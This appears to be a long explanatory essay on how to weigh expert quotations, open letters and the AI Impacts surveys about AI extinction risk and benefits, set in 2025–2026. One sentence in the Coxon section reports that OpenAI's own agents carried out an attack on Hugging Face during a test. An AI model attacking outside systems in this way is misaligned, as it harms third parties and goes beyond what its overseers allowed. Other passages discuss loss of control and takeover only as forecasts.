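A few examples are enough to refute some claims. In 2015 several articles contrasted famous outsiders who feared AI, such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, with "genuine" AI researchers, who supposedly did not. Alexander answered in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, also on Slate Star Codex, by listing ten contemporary researchers and the computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The ten included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning.

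Alexander's stated rule was to include only full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, or respected scientists at large companies. They also had to work on AI and have made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or both. (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding.) Krakovna (2015) repeated the rule when she recommended the list to readers of the Future of Life Institute in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*.

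Russell alone is enough to refute the claim that real AI researchers don't worry about harm from AI, so it doesn't matter that Alexander selected people for their views. That selection would ruin an estimate of how many researchers were worried. Alexander's high bar for prestige matters more than the number of names, because it rules out the objection that the people on the list aren't real experts.

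The list still shows less than it might seem to. People could qualify by expecting superhuman machines soon, even if they didn't dread them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the list, welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. Alexander worried that his list would suggest a field divided into hostile camps. He pointed out that Yann LeCun and Eric Horvitz, whom journalists often quoted as sceptics, had both said the risk deserved some precautions. He used a survey to describe what researchers expected on average.

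Hardly anyone could now deny that some serious researchers are afraid of AI. The usual claim has become that only a few are, and naming ten of them doesn't refute that.

### A good argument survives selection

Some quotations give a reason as well as an opinion. Eric Xing says the laboratory steps in an AI-designed pandemic would probably fail. Whether he is right depends on biology, not on how the reporter found him. How reporters choose experts still affects which arguments readers see. A reader who has seen five good arguments for one side needs to know whether anyone has looked equally hard for arguments on the other.

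A quotation can also describe something that few outsiders could have observed. For example, Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that models were doing more of the company's work every month, including designing experiments and analysing their results. If this is accurate, it is just as important when one person says it as when a thousand do. But it is hard to check, because most people who could confirm or deny it also work for Anthropic.

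A statement against the speaker's own interest is more likely to be sincere. A Google employee wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made AI catastrophes much more likely. He had little to gain by saying this, so he probably believes it, though he could still be wrong. A speaker's interests are also easy to misjudge. A chief executive who asks for rules that would slow the whole industry may be making a sacrifice or seeking protection from competitors.

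Yudkowsky warns that people who have learned about filtered evidence can misuse the idea to dismiss anything they dislike. Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side can't assume that a one-sided opponent is hiding others, so the opponent's facts still count in full. In the comments under his list, Alexander made the related complaint that critics who dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant have nobody left to believe.

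### Whether rival camps correct each other

If worried and unworried researchers each publicise the evidence that suits them, the public might end up seeing all of it, and the effects of selection might cancel out. The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined this possibility in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, using a mathematical model in which interested parties supply information that a decision-maker can verify.

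They found that a sufficiently shrewd decision-maker may not need competing parties. A buyer who knows what a seller could prove, and what the seller wants, can assume that anything left out is unfavourable. If a used-car dealer doesn't mention the mileage, it is presumably high, so dealers with decent cars have to disclose theirs to avoid being grouped with the worst. When the decision-maker is naive or badly informed, competition between the parties isn't generally enough to reveal all the relevant information. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for shrewdness and prior knowledge. In other situations the decision-maker needs both rival informants and a sceptical attitude.

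The encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom* gives the conditions under which a court case brings out the truth. The parties must be equally well informed and have access to verifiable evidence. One of them must also want the decision that even a naive judge would reach with all the facts.

AI news often meets the condition of opposed interests. For example, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni polled other researchers and argued that his results refuted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned about superintelligent machines. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, objected that Etzioni had not addressed the arguments that made Bostrom's book influential. Anyone who read both articles got the claim and the correction. Unlike a jury, though, readers don't have to hear both sides.

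The other conditions mostly don't hold. The two sides are not equally informed, because company staff know things about unreleased systems that their critics don't. Readers can verify that a researcher said something, but not that a forecast for 2040 is right. Yudkowsky also notes that courtroom logic suits questions with two sides, but many real questions, including this one, have more. A researcher who expects AI to bring moderate benefits and moderate trouble has no organised camp to publicise that view.

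Readers also can't easily treat silence as bad news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses sellers whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The buyer can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding a bad result or has no result to report, so some information always stays hidden. Similarly, if a news story about AI catastrophe includes no calm researcher, readers can't tell whether the reporter couldn't find one or didn't try.

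Competition in AI news can therefore be expected to expose false statements and bring out the main arguments, but not to show how many researchers hold each view. Each camp can keep naming more researchers who agree with it, and no one will know the proportion on each side without counting them.

### Open letters are quotations with a count

An open letter seems to solve this problem by showing how many people endorse a statement. "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, is a good test. thezvi reproduces its full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated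 AI development".

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* made this clear, but CNN ran the opposite claim as its headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the many signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause.

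The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the letter's signatory list on the day of publication. It had 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) reported a total of 1,324 a few days later. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, but also people who are not researchers, such as a recruiter, a content producer and an account executive. Hubinger and Coxon also signed, so anyone who treats the Scripps News story and the letter as separate evidence counts both men twice.

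A count of signatures means little without the number of people who could have signed. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, divided an early tally of signatures by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
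| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

These shares are minimums. If 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, then at least about 9.8% were willing to endorse the request, which rules out support from only one employee in twenty. The letter is therefore more informative than ten quotations, which would rule out only the very smallest shares. But we can't tell from it whether 15% of a company's staff agree or 90%. The Google row is especially rough, because its denominator seems to cover only DeepMind, while the signatories include someone from Google Cloud.

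It would be more useful to divide the number of signatures by the number of people who saw the letter and could have signed it, but nobody seems to have published that second number. The 1,095 signatures would be 4% if the organisers reached all 26,259 employees, but 37% if they reached only 3,000. Thezvi suggests that the effort focused on senior staff, and that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. A separate figure for research staff would also help, because a salesperson not signing isn't evidence about scientific opinion.

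Even if we knew how many employees could have signed, it would be hard to tell why the rest didn't. Some presumably disagreed with the letter. Others may never have seen it, may distrust governments, or may have found it too weak. Nate Soares, who was not eligible to sign, criticised it for "softpedaling" the danger, and an employee who shared his view could have refused for that reason. Others may have been afraid to sign. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes an earlier letter in which current and former staff complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names, so other employees may well have decided that even signing anonymously was too risky.

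Anthropic's employees may instead have felt pressure to sign, because their chief executive signed the letter and the company endorsed it. Signing carried little risk for them and may have pleased the chief executive. This could explain part of the gap between Anthropic's 9.8% and the other companies' shares, although Anthropic may also attract people who worry more.

People with very different views can sign the same statement. Among the seventy signatories who had left comments by the end of the first day, a data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were most likely but considered the risk of catastrophe high enough to take seriously. An operations manager at Anthropic called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". A Google scientist believed that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, but signed because careful planning would be better than improvising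 in a crisis. Counting signatures therefore shows how many of these people want the tools built, but not how many expect AI to turn out badly.

The same people may sign one letter and refuse another. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares several. LeCun, a sceptic about extinction, agreed to the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for developing AI. Bengio and Russell signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but few leaders of AI companies did. Later that year, company leaders supported a statement that named the risk of extinction but demanded no restrictions, so their refusal to sign the pause letter was poor evidence that they thought AI was safe.

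Refusals to sign are easier to interpret when people explain them. Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed another open letter that summer, which supported open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). An observer might have concluded that the company wanted to ban such models. Three days later, Anthropic published its position. It said it had never advocated a ban, but it called for a crackdown on large-scale copying of AI models' abilities. Employees who don't sign a letter rarely publish an explanation. To learn what they think, someone would have to ask all of them the same question and let them answer "no" or "not sure".

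## Read each quotation for what it claims

Once you have allowed for how a writer chose a researcher, you still need to work out what the researcher claimed. Two experts who both seem to give the odds of disaster may mean different events, decades or conditions. You can catch most of these differences with seven checks, none of which requires technical knowledge.

1. Find the full sentence, and read what comes before and after it.
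2. Identify the event. It could be extinction, loss of control, mass unemployment or a cure for cancer.
3. Find the time horizon, which is the period the prediction covers.
4. Look for conditions, which often begin with "if" or "unless".
5. Decide whether the speaker is reporting a personal belief or other people's.
6. Look up the speaker's work, pay and earlier predictions.
7. Note the date.

### Coxon was mostly describing his colleagues

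Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. In the most alarming one, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes at length, he wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and he gave the end of the decade as the date. He was clear about the event and the date, but "could" fits any chance above zero, and he didn't say how many of the people building AI he meant. Because he was reporting what his colleagues think, the best way to check his claim is to ask them.

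Two of them replied publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising very capable systems, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both work on safety, so they may hear more worry than colleagues in sales do. A staff survey could test Marks's claim about seniority and would be more useful than another endorsement.

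Coxon's other posts qualify his famous sentence about killing us all. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish press report, translates the whole thread. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake for civilisation, so by his own account "the people building AI" describes Anthropic better than OpenAI. He also considered the disaster avoidable, which the famous sentence alone does not show. He was optimistic that the companies could coordinate, and thought that warnings such as the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out during a test, had made agreements between American laboratories more workable.

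Paraphrases changed his claim further. Fortune (2026) reported that "some working on AI development" believe the technology could threaten human life. "Some" is weaker than "the people building AI", and many ordinary technologies threaten human life without being able to kill everyone. Newport, a critic, instead overstated Hubinger's reply in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presenting an employee's estimate of a danger as a company's threat.

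Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of data. He saw up close how fast the systems were improving, but he was not an alignment researcher. *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reports that he had spent three years at the two companies, only about four months of them at Anthropic. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) repeats a report that he joined Anthropic in July, which would make it about two months. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would come under pressure to do so. His resignation is therefore a warning about where the race leads rather than a report of specific wrongdoing.

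### Hubinger gave a number, and Hinton agreed it was reasonable

Hubinger makes two claims in his reply. He describes what Anthropic's staff believe when he says "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and gives his own estimate when he says "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that this estimate is neither a company forecast nor a measurement. It is also only a minimum, so the probability he has in mind could be 11% or 60%.

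Hubinger's ten years run to September 2036, at least five years past the end of the decade that Coxon mentioned. The two periods are easy to confuse. For example, paddo quotes Hubinger correctly, but the summary of the same post gives his estimate for extinction as "over 10% this decade".

Hubinger also said that present chatbots pose a low extinction risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He fears a superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A present chatbot's failure at a simple task is therefore not evidence against his claim.

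That same week Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC's Newsnight that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The number, event and time frame all match Hubinger's, so the interviewer was probably asking about Hubinger's figure. If so, Hinton was judging someone else's estimate, which is a weaker claim than offering his own. Someone whose own estimate was 4% or 20% could also call 10% not unreasonable. Counting the two men as independent sources for the same number would be a mistake.

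Hinton's earlier figures show why the horizon matters. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, but doesn't give a period. When he used that range on BBC radio in December 2024, he was talking about the next thirty years. Leaving out the horizons makes him seem slightly calmer by 2026, even though he has accepted about the same risk in a third of the time.

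Some people whom reporters counted as backing Coxon were making different claims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd", but he named neither an event nor a probability. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) dates his remark to the Sunday before Coxon resigned. According to Chivers, Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control in "the very near term", but Christiano attached conditions. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment", and he says most people "could die" if that happens.

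David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned with a warning about the company's safety culture. TheZvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, admires him for it but notes that Robinson isn't especially worried about existential risk. It would therefore be a mistake to count his resignation as a prediction of extinction.

### The Palisade interviews

At the end of September 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on frominside.ai. Reuters had exclusive early access, and The Jerusalem Post ran the Reuters story as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

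According to the Czech site SMARTmania, Palisade explained in the project's FAQ that it approached people through its own contacts, and that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say. Members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and at first released 12. Readers could not tell whether the other ten people were calmer, more frightened or just slower to approve the footage.

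The organiser, Palisade Research, also has a position. It wrote that it broadly agreed with Coxon, and in a fundraising post it described helping Nate Soares prepare for interviews about his book on extinction. His press appearances and the Palisade videos therefore come partly from the same effort. Only one of the twelve, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic. He left in 2022 and later launched Palisade (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

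The interviewees made different claims. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% or more, and called that "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, gave no figure in the published extracts, but said that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

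They also disagreed about what to do. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger, and that his leaving wouldn't stop the companies from building these systems. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much competition traps them and should "just slow down". Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* found no shared solution in the interviews.

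Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said it was "anybody's guess" whether people would end up curing cancer, losing every job or "maybe all dead". A headline that mentioned only one of these outcomes would leave out his main point, that nobody knows which will happen.

Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers that they should certainly distrust what she said because the laboratory pays her. This is sensible advice, but she still has a conflict of interest after admitting it, and viewers can't tell from her warning whether to suspect her of understating or overstating the danger.

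Several participants said that laboratories celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. The interviews leave little doubt that some safety staff at these companies are very worried. But because of how Palisade recruited the participants, we can't tell from the interviews what share of their colleagues agree.

### Why the figures can't be averaged

The table shows that the figures from Hinton, Hubinger and others are mostly for different claims, although International Business Times describes them as "different numbers on the same claim". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Soares predicts extinction if somebody builds superintelligence, as he explained to Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. Christiano's figure comes from lectures he gave after his September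 warning, published by Christiano and Wiblin (2026) in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Coxon's entry has no number.

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Time horizon | Condition | Whose belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | None ("could") | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None | His colleagues' |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills everyone | Ten years | None | His own |
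| Hinton | 10% | AI kills everyone | Ten years | None | A figure he called not unreasonable |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | Not given | None given | His own |
| Nanda | At least 10% | AI causes extinction | Not given | None given | His own |
| Christiano | About 50% | AI takeover | Not given | People build AI as fast and as easily as they can | His own |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | None given | His own |
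| Soares | "Most likely" | Everyone dies | Not given | Someone builds superintelligence | His own |

The mean of the six numbers, about 26%, isn't the probability of any event, because two of the numbers are minimums and the events range from everyone dying to an unspecified bad result.

A missing time horizon can even change which estimate is higher. If Irving's 50% covers the next hundred years, with the same risk in each decade, it works out to 6.7% per decade, which is below Hubinger's minimum. If it covers only the next ten years, it is five times that minimum.

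The conditions a forecast assumes and the event it predicts matter just as much. Christiano's coin toss, a 50% chance of an AI takeover, applies only if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Suppose he gave that condition a 40% chance, and put the risk of a takeover at 20% if people were more careful. His overall chance of a takeover would be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20%, or 32%. If he also thought that one takeover in four would kill everyone, his chance of extinction from a takeover would be 8%. These inputs are invented, apart from his 50%, but they show how two people who both mention a coin toss could put the chance of extinction at 8% and 50%.

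Only Hubinger's and Hinton's figures cover the same event over the same period, and Hinton was probably responding to Hubinger's. Even these figures aren't precise. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and Hinton once told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of calling their products dangerous to advertise how powerful they are. They think frightening statements raise the companies' valuations and invite regulation that only the largest firms can afford. The timing made the charge plausible, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a price that could value it at $2 trillion. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, noted the timing and also asked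 what Marks could mean by outcomes "similarly bad" to extinction.

Coxon replied that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, though, so he has some financial interest. The people in the Palisade videos said their concerns were sincere, but this is weak evidence because someone who was marketing would say the same.

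People's actions, and their timing, are better evidence. Researchers were leaving over these fears well before the share sale. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, Kokotajlo's from OpenAI in 2024 and several others. Hubinger also wrote that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, which he would be unlikely to write if he were trying to promote the company. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, responded to Coxon's claims by demanding that Anthropic's share sale be put on hold. Whatever his motive, a company trying to sell shares is unlikely to want that response.

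Other evidence fits either explanation. Sceptics found that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. He had clearly planned his announcement, but a sincere person who believed that everyone's life was at stake would have planned one too. Reuters reported that Anthropic intended to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies disclose risks to investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what the executives believe.

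The charge fits company statements better than individual ones. Amodei, who had just called for the industry to slow its progress, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But as paddo points out, Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary, while Amodei's plan did not involve halting training. Such a plan lets Anthropic look like the responsible company to build the technology, even if Amodei's fears are sincere.

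Anonymous sources at least aren't seeking fame. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a November Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most capable internal models could be safely released. Axios based the report on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Anonymous employees can still own shares, though, and readers can't check who they are. Doubting that particular models can be safely released is also a weaker claim than predicting that everyone will die.

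### Promises of benefit need the same checks

The best-known promise comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He made clear that he was describing a world in which everything goes right, and that the 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, not when he published the essay. Shorter versions tend to leave out both points, and a reader who misses them will think he promised cures for most diseases by 2034. He also gave a 25% chance of things going very badly, which is consistent with his prediction because the prediction covers only the case where they go well.

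Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, told the American programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". His record is unusually relevant, since he shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structures of proteins and ran a company that uses AI to discover drugs. But "maybe" isn't a probability, and his record is in speeding up the search for drugs, a much smaller achievement than ending disease would be.

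Some claims by Sam Altman of OpenAI are much easier to test than others. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes Altman's statement in a June 2025 essay that "the takeoff has started". No observation could clearly refute that. In the same essay, Altman predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights". This prediction is easier to test because it gives a date.

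Whether the prediction came true depends on what counts as an insight. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and in October it released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by AI. Klainerman, a mathematician, accepts that many of the claimed results are correct but denies that they show AI can invent new concepts. He and Altman could therefore judge the prediction differently based on the same proofs.

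Altman's statements about products need the most caution. Around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, he said the model felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every topic. He was describing a feeling, there was no agreed test for the claim, and he was selling the product. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that many users found the model disappointing.

A confident promise can also come from someone outside the companies. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July of that year that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and that it would propose conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. He was unusually specific about what would happen, although "a few years" is imprecise about when. Klainerman called the prediction irresponsible, partly because it discourages young mathematicians. That is a reason to be careful about making the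 prediction, but it doesn't affect whether the prediction is true.

### Sceptics also make several claims at once

Yann LeCun, one of the field's pioneers, dismisses the extinction percentages as gut feelings, according to International Business Times. Hinton has said the same, so this objection to the numbers doesn't by itself show how large the danger is. LeCun went further in 2024, when he told the Wall Street Journal that fears of AI as an existential threat were "complete B.S." The International Business Times article still describes him as Meta's, but he left at the end of 2025 to start a company that is developing an alternative to language models. He held his scientific view long before that, though he now also has a commercial reason to stress the limits of language models.

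Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of exaggerated claims about AI, could be quoted on either side of a story about Coxon. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans, but considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes his longer reaction, in which he rejected Coxon's date and thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but called the account of how the two laboratories think "disconcerting (and plausible)".

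Talking Points Memo also relays his complaint that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields where they imagine a catastrophe would start. The same complaint applies to AI researchers who promise to cure diseases.

People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, called the reaction to Coxon a "doom loop". His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time and was moving its classified work to other suppliers. Sacks said in 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan added that the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence was "effectively proven wrong". One disappointing product could not prove that, and the claim can't be checked without a date for "imminent".

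The best evidence of a speaker's record is the speaker's own words. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of having found further progress implausible at each new generation of OpenAI's models since 2019. If accurate, that is a poor record, but Alexander was trying to win an argument with Pinker, so it is worth checking the accusation against what Pinker wrote at the time.

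### "People should stop training radiologists now"

Unlike most of these predictions, one of Hinton's can already be scored. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

He predicted what would happen and how soon, and he gave advice that somebody could have followed. He was a leading expert on the image-recognition methods involved, but he wasn't a doctor.

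Five years later, hospitals were still hiring radiologists. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. The clinic was also using AI extensively, to sharpen images, take routine measurements and flag possible abnormalities. In studies, some AI systems had matched specialists at particular tasks. But radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and interpret scans alongside patients' medical histories, and software that reads one kind of image well doesn't do those things.

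Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists together to interpret most medical images within a few years, making radiologists more efficient. That prediction is much more careful than the one he made in Toronto. A medical school that had followed his original advice would have stopped training specialists whom hospitals were still trying to recruit nine years later.

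## Read the questions and answers: the AI Impacts surveys, 2016 to 2024

A survey can show what AI researchers think as a group only if it doesn't select respondents for their opinions. The longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have run four times since 2016. Respondents answered several versions of the main questions, and two of those versions produced dates more than half a century apart, but news stories usually report only one percentage or one date from a round.

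### Four rounds of nearly the same questions

AI Impacts sends its surveys to researchers who recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022, these were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the project added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and it kept all six venues in 2024. Most recipients don't reply, which limits what the results can show about the whole field.

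The questions have hardly changed, so you can compare one round with another. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods that the team tested the questions by having people explain aloud, as they took the survey, what they thought each question meant and how they were arriving at an answer.

Each respondent sees only some of the questions, chosen at random, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. This keeps the survey short and lets the team compare wordings of the same question. Randomly assigned groups should hold roughly the same opinions, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording.

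In 2023, only 655 of the 2,778 respondents answered a question about human extinction within a hundred years. Nearly all the others answered one of two similar questions that the survey had randomly assigned them instead, so the low count doesn't mean that three quarters of respondents refused to answer.

The table gives the main results of each round. Each date is the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. FAOL stands for *full automation of labor*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The last two columns come from the most general question about extinction or disempowerment.

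| Round | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Extinction or disempowerment, median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | Not asked | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% | Shown only as a bar in a chart |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% | 18.3% |

AI Impacts published the December 2024 round only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 results here come from the press account in Portfolio, not from the report, so they are worth checking against the original before relying on them. For example, Portfolio gives the 2022 round's date for HLMI as 2059, but Grace and colleagues give 2060. AI Impacts' website also wrongly describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 round had over a thousand more respondents.

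The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months after the 2022 round, when ChatGPT came out. The new venues don't explain the jump, because the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. The forecast could change as much and as quickly again, in either direction.

### Most respondents are hopeful, but few rule out disaster

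Every respondent divides 100% probability among the five long-run effects of HLMI described earlier. The survey gives rapid growth in human flourishing as its example of an extremely good outcome and human extinction as its example of an extremely bad one.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts concluded that few respondents were confident optimists or pessimists. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%.

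The 68% is the share of researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. It doesn't measure how hopeful each person was. A researcher who gave good outcomes 41% and bad ones 40% counts as an optimist, and so does one who gave them 95% and 1%. The figure also doesn't mean that good outcomes have a 68% chance.

The medians for the five outcomes are easy to misread in another way. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, reports these:

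| Effect on humanity | Median answer, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 5% |
| Total | 80% |

Each respondent's five answers had to add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 80%. This is because the median for each row is the middle answer in that row, and different people supply the middle answers. Suppose three researchers divide 100% among good, neutral and bad outcomes. The first answers 80%, 10% and 10%, the second 10%, 80% and 10%, and the third 10%, 10% and 80%. The median for each outcome is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%, and they don't show that each researcher thought one outcome was much more likely than the others.

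It would therefore be wrong to add the first two rows and say that researchers saw a 45% chance of a good outcome. A single forecast made up of all five figures would have to use the means, which do add up to 100%.

The median probability respondents gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023, while the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three rounds. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, so respondents as a group did not treat earlier arrival as a reason to expect a worse result.

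### Three ways to ask about extinction

The five-part question doesn't show what respondents mean by "extremely bad", so each respondent also gets one of three direct questions near the end of the survey. All three cover disempowerment as well as extinction. The results below are from 2023.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
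| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The third version adds a time limit, which can only make the event less likely, so its answers should be lower than those to the first, and they are. The second version should also produce lower answers than the first, because it covers only catastrophes caused by losing control of AI, and people could also cause one by using AI that does exactly what they tell it to. Yet respondents gave the narrower event a median of 10% and the broader one a median of 5%.

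Describing a particular way for something to happen often makes it seem more likely, which may be what happened here. The two groups' answers also differ much less than their medians do. Most people answer in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. The median is therefore 5% when slightly under half of a group says 10% or more, and 10% when slightly over half does. Here the shares were 47% and 51%. Even if both groups held identical opinions, a four-point gap between groups this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the medians were in the same order in 2022.

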